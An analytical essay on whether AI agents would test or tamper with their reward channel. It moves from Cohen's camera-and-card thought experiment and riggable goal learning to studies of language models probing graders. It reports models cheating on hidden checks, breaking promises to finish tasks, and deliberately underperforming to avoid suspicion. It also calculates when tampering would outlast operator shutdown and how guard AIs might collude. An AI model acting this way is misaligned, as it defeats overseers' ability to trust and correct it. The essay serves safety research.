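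In the essay, Cohen gives rough estimates, deliberately biased toward optimism, for the extremely advanced agents that developers would build if they didn't try to avoid the assumptions. He gives a 40% chance that rational planning about information will fail in at least 40% of these agents, and a 5% chance that it will fail in at least 90% of them.

Ordinary training might lead agents to take more risks than rational planning would. Developers often train agents in simulations that restart after every failure, so an agent can experiment there without lasting loss. Cohen and colleagues warn that algorithms which assume they can recover from every mistake may fail catastrophically in a world where they cannot. An agent that never encountered a trap in training could underestimate the danger of putting a card in front of the camera and run a test that a better-informed agent would decline.

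## Tests that change the agent or bias what it learns

The theorem that free information never hurts assumes that looking changes only what the chooser believes. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes a choice in which looking also changes how much an option is worth. You can read a crime novel or a biography, and you prefer the novel because you enjoy the suspense. Before choosing, you may look up who the villain is. Suppose that, whoever the villain is, the novel is worth 10 to you unspoiled and 4 spoiled, and the biography is worth 7. You get 10 if you choose without looking, but if you look first, you will switch to the biography and get 7.

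The card test could similarly change what the agent pursues. An agent that puts a card in front of its camera learns which number reaches it, but it also receives that number as a reward, and in many learning algorithms a reward changes what the agent pursues next. An agent that foresaw this change might leave the card alone even if nobody could catch it. The test could also cause the result it appears to reveal, if the agent's eventual aim depends on whether it ran the test.

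### Why an agent might refuse to try

In *Reward button alignment*, Steven Byrnes, who studies the risks of brain-like AI, imagines that programmers connect an AI's reward to a physical button on a wall. He compares the button to an addictive drug. Just as people don't become addicted by learning that a drug exists, the AI would not want the button pressed until it had experienced a few "hits" of reward from it.

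The agent has a model of the world and a value function, which is a learned estimate of how good a plan or situation is. It picks a plan using its current value function, carries out the plan, and then adjusts the value function to fit the reward it received. A reward the agent has never received therefore cannot have shaped the value function it uses to choose, even if the agent knows exactly how to get that reward.

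Suppose an agent has learned to value work on the box at 0.8. It values having a card in front of the camera at 0, because that has never brought a reward, so it keeps working. Then a cleaner accidentally leaves a card with a 1 on it in front of the camera. If each reward moves the card's value halfway toward 1, that value rises to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875. After the third reward, the agent prefers the card to work. Byrnes thinks a capable agent would need only a few such rewards, just as a person can plan a return trip to a restaurant after one good meal.

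An agent that understood all this might deliberately refuse the test, as many people refuse to try highly addictive drugs. Suppose it cares about the number on the box and expects the card to leave it caring only about what the camera sees. By its present values, the ordinary policy is worth 0.8 per step and a future spent holding up cards is worth 0. The test is therefore a bad choice by those values, even though the agent would receive the maximum reward from then on. The agent also has nothing to gain from the test, because it has no doubt about what it cares about.

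Byrnes expects such agents to have more mixed motives. They would probably want reward to some extent for its own sake, as most people like to feel good but wouldn't give up everything else for it. Let *w* be the weight an agent gives to the reward it receives, and 1 − *w* the weight it gives to the number on the box. The ordinary policy is worth 0.8 to this agent, since both numbers are 0.8. Watching a card with a 1 on it is worth *w*, so the agent would welcome the change only if *w* were above 0.8. Cohen's agent would tamper without a test if its probability for the proximal model were above the same figure. A test can raise that probability, but evidence about the equipment doesn't change *w*, because *w* is part of the agent's values.

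The argument for refusal holds only if the test would greatly change the agent's values. In the example, one step with the card raises its value only to 0.5, and the agent then goes back to work. An agent with a mild interest in reward could try a single card without becoming addicted, if it knew when to stop.

The argument also assumes that the agent came to care about the box. According to Byrnes, the value function most easily learns to value a noticeable event that reliably comes just before the reward. The number on the box and the camera's picture of it have both come just before the reward at every step. The ambiguity between the distal and proximal models therefore also applies to what training taught the agent to want. An agent that had come to want the camera to record high numbers would already like the idea of a card.

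### Whether the agent would seek out the button

Alex Turner also uses a button as an example in *Reward is not the optimization target*. A person trains an agent by pressing the button whenever the agent puts trash in a trash can. Each press strengthens the computations that led to it, which are mostly about recognizing trash, picking it up and carrying it to the can. Later the agent learns that it could press the button itself, and that doing so would make it press the button more in the future. Turner argues that it has no motive to do this, because its training has never strengthened thoughts about getting reinforced. If it wants trash put away, it even has a reason to avoid the button, because an agent that spends its time pressing buttons won't pick up trash.

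Turner argues that when an agent gets reward only by reaching a goal, training selects for reaching the goal as strongly as it selects for collecting reward. If the goal is the only red object around, training also selects for reaching red objects. Selecting for agents that collect a lot of reward therefore may not produce agents that pursue reward. Evolution, for example, selected people for passing on their genes but did not produce people who pursue that above everything else.

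Turner limits this claim in several ways. The essay mainly concerns "model-free" algorithms, which adjust an agent's behavior after each reward without using a model of the world. Turner accepts that AIXI would maximize reward, and suspects that whether other designs would depends mainly on how much of their computation goes into searching through plans as they act. An agent that pressed the button by accident early in training could also learn to keep pressing it, so Turner recommends keeping the button out of reach until the agent can predict what pressing it would do. In a note from 2025, Turner adds that language models learn about reward from text before reinforcement learning begins, so training might strengthen thoughts about reward after all.

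### Cohen's replies

When an interviewer on Hear This Idea raised Turner's essay, Cohen suggested avoiding the word "reward". By "reward" he means any observation that an agent treats as evidence about what to aim for, such as the score in an unfamiliar video game. He expects that an agent trained to watch the score might interfere with its own view of it, to find out whether to pursue the events that raise the score or the score it sees.

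Turner's trash collector always has the same job, so it doesn't have to work out what to aim for. Turner would say it wants trash put away, while Cohen would say it is convinced that reward comes from putting trash away. Cohen thinks these describe the same agent, but he prefers his own description because it makes clear that designers would have to give the agent an enormous bias toward one hypothesis.

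But the two descriptions predict different behavior if the bias is not total. An agent that thinks the odds against the proximal model are a billion to one would still run a test that sacrificed little reward, if it had enough steps left. An agent that wants trash put away would run the test only if the result helped it with the trash, no matter how many steps it had left.

Turner offers evolution as a counterexample to Cohen's view that an agent won't be far better than people at collecting reward unless it is trying to collect it. Cohen considers it a poor counterexample because evolution is slow and acts only through real lives. Sperm banks, for example, haven't existed long enough to affect how people evolved. A training algorithm with a model of the world can simulate situations that haven't happened yet and correct an agent whose habits would bring it little reward in them.

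Rehearsal also weakens Byrnes's point that an agent needs to receive real rewards. If the agent's model equates reward with the number the camera records, the agent predicts a reward when it imagines holding up a card, so the value it assigns to that action can rise before it has touched a card. Under the distal model, imagining the card adds no predicted reward. Rehearsal can give the agent a motive based on what it believes about the channel, but it can't show whether that belief is true.

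Cohen's argument fits agents whose software ranks plans by the reward it predicts for them. Receiving 0.9 from a card changes such an agent's predictions but not its rule for choosing, and it has no other values that the test could change. Byrnes and Turner seem right about agents that choose by preferences shaped by earlier rewards, especially if they do a familiar job and can foresee what the card would do to them. Some agents receive no reward after training, so they couldn't read the result of a card test. Cohen expects such agents to be of limited use where the task keeps changing.

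The case is harder when an agent with learned preferences must keep learning new tasks from feedback. Cohen is right that it has to pay attention to the score. But it might use the score to find out what to do, as a student uses a teacher's corrections, without wanting the feedback for its own sake. Whether it would gain anything by holding up a card depends on how it turns feedback into a goal.

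### When learning a goal means choosing it

In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) study agents that learn their reward function while already trying to maximize it. The agent considers several reward functions, each of which scores every possible history of actions and observations. Its learning process assigns a probability to each function based on the history so far. In the paper's example, a child asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and settles on whatever that parent says. A child who ends up wanting to be a banker gets a reward of 10 for becoming one, while a child who ends up wanting to be a doctor gets only 1 for becoming one.

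A learning process is uninfluenceable if the agent learns about its goal only by learning facts about its environment. In symbols,

P(*R* | *h*) = Σ P(*R* | *μ*) · P(*μ* | *h*)

where *R* is a reward function, *h* is the agent's history, and the sum covers every environment *μ* that the agent considers possible. The agent's actions can affect how much it finds out about the environment, but not which reward function goes with each environment. The child's learning is uninfluenceable if the parents always agree and the child doesn't know what they think. Asking either parent then reveals the same fact.

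A learning process is riggable if the agent's choice of policy can change the reward function it learns, on average. Suppose a child asks one parent which career to pursue, knowing that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor". The child can then choose the career by choosing which parent to ask. An agent that wants a high score will ask the mother if it is easier to get one as a banker.

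The child would ask the mother even at a certain loss. Suppose asking her takes 1 off the score under both reward functions. The child still asks her and scores 9, because asking the father would lead to a score of only 1. Yet someone who wanted to be a banker or a doctor would have done better without the penalty. Armstrong and colleagues prove that any riggable process can lead to such a loss if one swaps or rescales its reward functions in the right way.

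An agent can also manipulate a process that isn't riggable. For example, suppose a coin toss will decide whether an agent plays White or Black in a chess game. It normally earns 1 if its own side wins, but before the toss it can reverse this, so that it earns 1 if its opponent wins. The process isn't riggable because the chance that the agent will want White to win is one half either way. The agent will still choose the reversal, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

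### The child's question on a grid

Armstrong and colleagues simulated the child's problem on a four-by-three grid. From the agent's starting point, the money is one square north, a stethoscope one square south, the father one square west and the mother two squares east. The banker reward function gives 10 for reaching the money, and the doctor reward function gives 1 for reaching the stethoscope. Both subtract 0.1 for every move.

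The researchers compared two agents. The standard agent gives each reward function a probability of one half until it visits a parent, then adopts the career that parent names. The counterfactual agent's goal is whatever the mother would say if the agent went straight to her, whether or not it does, and the researchers treated this as the correct goal. They trained the agents by trial and error, 1,000 times in each setup. The table shows the best policy for each agent and its expected score.

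| What the agent believes about the parents | Standard agent's policy | Score by its own goal | Score by the correct goal | Counterfactual agent's policy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | Takes the money at once | 9.9 |
| Both say doctor | Visits nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | Takes the stethoscope at once | 0.9 |
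| All four combinations equally likely | Visits the father and follows his advice | 5.2 | 2.45 | Visits the mother and follows her advice | 5.0 |
| They agree, either answer equally likely | Visits the father and follows his advice | 5.2 | 5.2 | Visits the father and follows his advice | 5.2 |

In the first case, the standard agent knows what the mother will say, but it still has to go and hear her answer because only that can change its goal. In the second, it knows that either parent would send it to the stethoscope, so it avoids them both and still half believes it should be a banker. Learning is riggable in both cases.

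In the third case, learning is influenceable but not riggable. The standard agent visits the father because he is closer, and it pursues the wrong career whenever the parents disagree. It does as well as the counterfactual agent only in the last case, where its learning is uninfluenceable.

### Whether the card discovers a goal or decides it

Cohen's agent has a single reward function, the sum of the numbers it receives, and nothing it observes can change that function. It is unsure only whether those numbers follow the box or the camera. The people who built the equipment settled this before the agent picked up a card, so the agent's test reveals the answer without affecting it. Armstrong and colleagues call this kind of learning uninfluenceable.

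An agent might instead treat the numbers it receives as evidence about its goal. Suppose it thinks its goal is either a high number on the box, with probability 0.6, or a high number at the camera, with probability 0.4. It adopts whichever goal matches all the rewards it has received. If it doesn't know how the equipment works, it may think there is a 40% chance that the card's number will arrive. Testing then can't push its goal in either direction on average, because the expected probability of the camera goal is 0.4 whether or not it runs the test.

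Now suppose the same agent knows exactly how the equipment works, so it is certain that the card's number will arrive. But it changes its goal only in response to rewards it has received, not rewards it knows it could receive. The learning process is now riggable, because the probability of the camera goal stays at 0.4 if the agent doesn't test and rises to 1 if it does.

If the ordinary policy earns 0.8 per step under either goal, the agent can raise this to 1 by running the test and then leaving up a card with a 1 on it. It would hold up the card to get a result it already knew, just as the standard agent in the grid walks over to the mother. The test determines the agent's goal but teaches it no fact, so the earlier formulas for the value of information would give the test no value.

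The designers would prefer an agent that took the card's number as a sign of interference and not as evidence about what to want. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) propose something similar in *Inverse Reward Design* for agents whose designers write down a reward function. Their agent treats the written function as an observation about what the designers want, and interprets it in light of the situations the designers had in mind. In new situations it plans cautiously, and their experiments suggest that this can reduce harmful side effects and reward hacking. An agent that interpreted received rewards this way would take into account that the designers had set up the camera with nothing in front of it, so it would learn very little about their wishes from the card's number.

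Armstrong and colleagues offer a general method for making a learning process uninfluenceable, which they illustrate with an envelope. An agent told to maximize whatever reward function will be in the envelope in an hour can write one itself. If it is told to maximize the function that would have been there had nobody turned it on, writing its own doesn't help, because what it writes is no evidence of what would otherwise have been there. For the magic box, the corresponding goal would be to maximize the number that would have come down the wire if the agent had left the channel alone. The agent might still use a card to learn how its camera works, but the card could not change its goal or help achieve it.

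To use this method, the designers would have to define exactly what counts as leaving the channel alone. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge the same difficulty in their own example, which requires defining "asking" and "parent". They also warn that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while the agent is running. So designers who want to keep correcting the agent's goal would probably give it a way to influence those corrections.

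## Whether the agent needs the test at all

Suppose the agent wants only the numbers it receives, so no card can change its goal, and suppose its test is quick, safe and reliable. The result is still useless if the agent would act the same way whatever it learned. The agent may also be able to work out the result without the test.

### When one plan is best either way

If the ordinary policy already earns 1 on every step, tampering can't improve on it, so the agent has no use for the test's result. An agent could rarely be certain of this, though. On Hear This Idea, Cohen said that a reward maximizer would act to raise its chance of perfect reward over the next million years from 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁷. If it receives a reward every second and any failure would lose all of it, this improvement is worth about 28 million units of reward. So a long horizon can make the result valuable even when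 the ordinary policy is almost perfect. But if the test has even odds of leading to this improvement, the agent should accept at most about a one in two million chance of permanent shutdown to run it.

The test result is also useless if a single plan does as well as possible under both models. The earlier calculations assumed that an agent that tampers neglects the box. Suppose instead that it can leave a card with a 1 on it in front of the camera and carry on working. It then earns 1 per step if the proximal model is true and 0.8 if the distal model is true, the same as it would earn by testing first. If the card takes up a little of its attention, so that the plan earns 0.78 under the distal model, testing first gains only 0.01 per step at even odds, compared with 0.1 for an agent that has to choose between the card and the box.

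This overlap doesn't help the designers, because the agent tampers straight away instead of testing first. The agent also learns which model is true from its first reward with the card in place. If that reward is 1, the agent has no further reason to work on the box.

Cohen describes another case in which the two models could lead an agent to act the same way. An agent convinced of the distal model might seek power to make sure that everything went well, and one convinced of the proximal model would seek it to protect its camera. An undecided agent could therefore start by gathering resources and put off the test until the two plans diverged. The plans would diverge sooner if the reward came from a person typing in how satisfied they were, because, as Cohen notes, that person might not be satisfied if the agent took over the world.

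### When tampering would probably fail

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) defines an instrumental goal as a means of obtaining reward. An agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event would increase its reward. So far, we have mostly assumed that the agent with the card can cause the event.

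Let *r* be the chance that tampering succeeds, and assume that failure ends all reward. If the proximal model is true, tampering earns *r* per step on average instead of 1, while the ordinary policy still earns *h*. When *r* is less than *h*, the agent does better by leaving the channel alone even if it is certain of the proximal model, and it would also leave the channel alone if it were certain of the distal model. Learning which model is true therefore wouldn't change its choice, whatever its prior and however long its horizon.

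If the agent would follow the ordinary policy without a test, the gain from testing becomes

*N*·*p*·[max(*r*, *h*) − *h*] − *c*

where max(*r*, *h*) is the larger of the two numbers. The table shows the gain before subtracting *c*, for an agent with even odds and 1,000 steps left.

| Chance that tampering succeeds | Ordinary policy earns 0.5 | Ordinary policy earns 0.8 | Ordinary policy earns 0.99 |
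|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 200 | 50 | 0 |
| 1 | 250 | 100 | 5 |

These figures assume that the agent only has to succeed once. In practice, operators could interrupt the tampering at any time, so an agent with a long future has to stay in control for a long time. Suppose that on every step there is a fixed chance *d* that somebody ends the tampering and all further reward. Over *N* steps, tampering then earns [1 − (1 − *d*)^*N*]/*d* on average. Tampering beats an ordinary policy that earns 0.8 per step only if *d* is below about one in 2,150 for an agent with 1,000 steps left, or below about one in 2.15 million for one with a million steps left.

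The case for testing therefore also depends on Cohen's last two assumptions, that the agent could seize control and that it would win a contest with people. An agent that expected to lose control of the camera soon after taking it would have little reason to find out whether the camera mattered, even if it could in fact have won. The value of the answer depends on the agent's own estimate of *r*, so an agent that wrongly expected to win would still value it.

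An agent could benefit without a complete takeover. If it quietly raised its reward from 0.80 to 0.85, it would gain on average as long as its overall chance of getting caught was below about 6%. But if Cohen is right that people would switch off any agent that misbehaved without taking over, weaker agents that understand their position would not run the test, and designers could not count on harmless early experiments to warn them.

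Designers might try to lower *r* by having other AI systems guard the channel. Cohen objects that a guard built to maximize its own reward would have the same weakness. A more advanced agent could offer to secure maximum reward for all of them, and the guards would have no reason to refuse. One interviewer suggested giving a second agent the goal of thwarting the first. Cohen called this unstable because any slip by one agent would give the other an advantage. His objection seems strong against guards that pursue long-term reward, but it doesn't apply to a simple alarm or a guard with a very short horizon.

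The chance of success that the agent needs also depends on how the operators respond to a failed attempt. If they only sent the agent back to work, any chance would be enough. An agent that now earns 0.8 per step would need a chance above 0.6 if they moved it to a job that earned 0.5. The threshold would reach 0.8 only if failure ended all reward.

### What the agent may already know

An equipment fault can accidentally give the agent the same kind of evidence as the card test. If the software misreads one number in 10,000 and the agent receives a reward every second, the agent will get about nine wrong readings a day. If each is as informative as the card test in the earlier illustration, which multiplied the odds by 19, recognizing two of them would take the agent from even odds to 361 to 1 in favor of the proximal model. Recognizing them is hard because the agent normally sees the box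 only through the same camera. It would need a second view of the box, a maintenance log, or some reason to think that the number couldn't have jumped from 0.6 to 0.8 and back within a second.

An agent that knows enough about cameras and computers to find the proximal model plausible may not need a fault or a test to confirm it. If the agent knows that its program maximizes whatever number arrives over the wire, it can predict what the card would do. This creates some tension in the argument, which requires an agent that knows enough to take the proximal model seriously but not enough to be sure of it.

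The range between those two points is wide when the agent has a long future. In the earlier example with a million steps left, testing before tampering was still worth 8,000 units at 99% confidence in the proximal model. The value drops below one unit only when the agent gives the distal model less than a one in 800,000 chance of being right. But an agent that tampers by holding up a card will see the result at once and can take the card down if it was wrong. A separate test is worth that much only if tampering requires something the agent can't undo, such as seizing control of the building.

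The agent could also learn the answer from documents. A wiring diagram or a description of the training program would show where the reward comes from. A statement of the designers' intentions would not settle this, because it would describe what they wanted rather than the equipment.

Everitt and colleagues point out that the program that calculates the reward typically runs on a nearby computer. An agent that can read this program could find out what earns reward without altering anything. It might still be wrong, since the file it reads could be an old copy or one that the designers never use.

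An agent that skips the test may leave the channel alone or tamper at once. If tampering earns nothing under the distal model, an agent that doesn't test should tamper when *p*·*r* is greater than *h*, where *p* is the probability it assigns to the proximal model. With *r* = 0.9 and *h* = 0.8, *p* must be above about 0.89. A wiring diagram could raise *p* above that before the agent had ever touched the camera. An agent that runs no experiments may therefore expect to be stopped, be satisfied with the distal model, or already know enough to tamper and be waiting for an opportunity.

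### Language models and their graders

Developers train large language models partly by reinforcement learning. On coding tasks, a program called a grader scores each attempt, often by running checks on the code. Under a distal model, reward depends on whether the code does what the user wanted, while under a proximal model it depends on whether the grader accepts the code.

Researchers have worried for several years that language models would interfere with their own reward process. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) warns that a model that pursues reward might eventually try to seize control of that process. It cites Anthropic's *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, a 2024 investigation of reward tampering, and Anthropic's 2025 study of reward hacking in production training. Its evidence that reward hacking is common when developers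 train models to code includes a 2025 report by the evaluation organization METR.

A model that reads or alters its grader might, like Cohen's agent, be trying to find out what earns reward. It might already know and be using that knowledge. Or it might be repeating something that training reinforced, without considering the grader. These cases can look identical in a record of the model's actions, but the model should respond differently in each if researchers change the situation.

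| What the researchers do | If the model is gathering information | If the model is using what it knows | If the model is repeating a habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell it how the grader works | It stops probing | It goes on exploiting the grader | Little changes |
| Convince it that the exploit no longer earns reward | It may look for something else | It stops | It goes on, at least for a while |
| Hide the results of its probing | It stops probing | Little changes | Little changes |

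A real model could do all three on a single task. Many of the studies also use benchmarks, where a model's score typically doesn't train it further and may not reach it during the task, in which case the model can't learn from the score.

### Looking for the hidden checks

The closest case to information gathering comes from METR's (2026) pre-release evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. On one task, the model used its intermediate submissions to get information about the hidden checks. On another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested in the same software setup, but did not publish the rate.

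The cheating was extensive enough to obscure what the model could do. METR estimates the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR notes that the prompts and the exact task wording can also affect how often a model cheats.

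When GPT-5.6 Sol made a submission designed to expose the checks, it was experimenting in the ordinary sense, because it acted to learn something it could use later. But it was learning which answers the checks would accept, which is useful only to an agent that already assumes the checks determine its score. Cohen's agent is unsure whether they do. GPT-5.6 Sol seems to have already adopted a proximal model and to have been filling in the details.

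Models also look for graders without interfering with them. Højmark and colleagues studied two checkpoints (saved copies of a model), one early and one late, from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. They ran each checkpoint on 507 samples of tasks meant to reveal whether a model was pursuing reward, and let it run commands. Both checkpoints searched for material such as grading scripts and answer keys in roughly a quarter to a third of samples, the later one more often. The researchers also counted cases where a model came across the grader while exploring and then inspected it. They caution that searching doesn't by itself show an intent to cheat, and an honest programmer might read the checks to learn what the code is supposed to do.

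*Incident-Arena* (2026), a benchmark in which agents repair faulty computer systems, distinguishes probing from exploiting. A language model judge gives each run a suspicion score from 0 to 1. A score of 0.3 or more counts as an attempt, which includes probing for solution files and mostly covers actions that didn't affect the outcome. A score of 0.85 or more counts as an exploit, which typically means the agent has a strategy for passing the checks without making the intended repair. An exploit counts as successful only if the agent also receives the award for the task. Recording the order of probing and exploitation would make these categories more informative. If agents exploited the system only after probing had revealed a weakness, that would suggest they were using what they learned.

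### Tampering that earns nothing

The coding benchmark *OWE-Bench* (2026) shows what happens when *r* is zero. It checked 2,912 trials by fourteen models for attempts to pursue the score without doing the engineering work, and found them in 38 trials (1.3%). Some models altered parts of the grading system, but this never raised a score because the final grading used its own clean copies of the code. Eight attempts of other kinds earned some reward, which was then set to zero. The model with the highest rate of attempts, 5.3%, ranked in the middle.

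A reward maximizer that knew about the clean copies would not have touched the grading machinery. The models that did may have thought it would work, or they may have been repeating something that had worked in training. They couldn't see how the benchmark would grade them, so they had reason to be uncertain. But a model learns nothing from altering a grader if it never finds out whether its score changed. The low overall rate of tampering is consistent with models that usually expected it to fail, and also with models that preferred to do the work.

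*Coding or Cheating?* (2026) found that nearly every leading model it tested tried to hack the reward, even in an environment hardened against it. The attempts recurred across problems, and the models often found a way to obtain the answer instead of working it out. The tasks were hard ones, chosen from a large generated pool by how much the reward varied over repeated attempts. The high share of models that tried to hack doesn't contradict the 1.3% in *OWE-Bench*, which is a share of trials and comes from tasks that weren't selected this way.

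Different models used similar sequences of commands, which might suggest habits learned from similar training. But capable models facing the same obstacles might also find the same solution independently. *Coding or Cheating?* reports that models differed in whether, how often and how far they escalated, and that some recognized they were in a benchmark while exploiting it. A model acting from a fixed habit would not need to recognize this. To find out whether the recognition affected behavior, researchers would have to change what a model believed about its situation and see whether it acted differently.

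### Changing what a model believes

Højmark and colleagues trained models on invented news articles, memos, technical guides and other documents that described what graders reward but never showed an AI acting on it. They trained one copy of each model to believe that the grader preferred one style of code and that another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, preferred the alternative. They trained a second copy to believe the reverse.

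The method includes a second authority because a model that learns only that graders like a certain style might adopt it after inferring that users like it too. When the grader and the users disagree, a model that follows the grader can't be doing so for the users' sake. To check this, the researchers trained each model to please a particular authority and tested whether the method could identify which one. It mostly could, although the model trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader on three of four sets of tasks.

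They then compared a grader that rewards honesty with one that rewards finishing the job. In one task, a model must promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain tool, and then finds that it can't finish without it. The late o3 checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time after learning that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time after learning that the grader rewarded honesty. The early checkpoint did so 40% and 24% of the time. In a second task, where the model could falsify a report, the difference was again large for the late checkpoint and small for the early one.

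The late checkpoint used information about the grader without running a test. An unthinking habit would not explain a difference of 78 percentage points between two copies with the same earlier training. Before reading any of the documents, this checkpoint had broken its promise about as often as the copy that learned the grader rewarded finishing, so it may already have believed this. But all this evidence comes from one training run, and training on the documents could have changed the models in other ways.

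The researchers also applied the method to models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained on coding tasks. During that training, the models had learned to cheat by changing the files that checked their work. In one version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the training increased the average shift toward the grader's preferred coding style from 33 to 86 percentage points. In a version of another model, Kimi K2.5, the shift was much smaller, growing from 2 to 15 points. Because the documents didn't mention the trick these models had learned, the result suggests that they had also learned a broader tendency to satisfy graders.

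Stating the grader's preference in a prompt worked less well. Some models suspected a trap and chose the other option, and the method failed to show that the late checkpoint was more reward-seeking than the earlier one. Anyone testing whether a model experiments on its reward would face the same problem, since the model might recognize the setup and behave as it thought the researchers wanted.

Højmark and colleagues also draw on Anthropic's system cards, which describe tests of its models. One describes Claude Mythos Preview gaining unauthorized access to the correct answers and then deliberately submitting a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks." The model already knew what would score well and was weighing the risk of getting caught. In Claude Fable 5, researchers found internal signals that distinguished easier-to-hack environments from harder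 ones. When they altered the model's internal activity to counteract its representation of the grader, its behavior changed and it earned less reward in training. This is good evidence that knowledge of the grader was helping the model earn reward, even when it didn't mention the grader in its written reasoning.

### Where the knowledge comes from

*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) measured how well a model could predict what an evaluator would accept, separately from how often it hacked the reward. In the paper's coding environment, models visibly hacked the reward only once they had developed this ability. By the end of training, models from three families, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, scored between 0.60 and 0.65 on the measure and hacked the reward 45% to 50% of the time. Instruction-tuned versions scored higher, between 0.68 and 0.82. The researchers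 think that safety training can keep some of this knowledge from showing up as hacking.

That ordering suggests the models acted on knowledge rather than blind habit, but it doesn't show that they experimented on purpose. A model could learn what its grader accepts through trial and error in training, without ever choosing an action in order to find out. It may then have little left to test by the time anyone evaluates it.

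How developers should respond depends partly on whether a model is acting from knowledge or habit. Anthropic wrote in 2026 that reducing reward hacking in reinforcement learning becomes harder as models advance, and that it had renewed its efforts to fix or remove training environments that encourage misaligned behavior. That work should help a great deal if models are repeating habits they learned in those environments, but it would help less with a model that can work out how a new grader operates by reading its code.

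None of these studies set out to test whether a model would give up reward to learn what its reward depends on, and no other published experiment seems to have done so. Such a study could give a model two possible sources of reward that had always agreed, and let it give up some reward to separate them and see the result. If the model thought each source equally likely to determine its reward, earned 0.8 per step and lost one unit by testing, it should separate the sources when 100 steps remain but not when only five do. It should also not separate them if the researchers had already told it which one determines its reward, or if it would have no chance to tamper later. A model that was only repeating a habit would separate them about equally often in every version.
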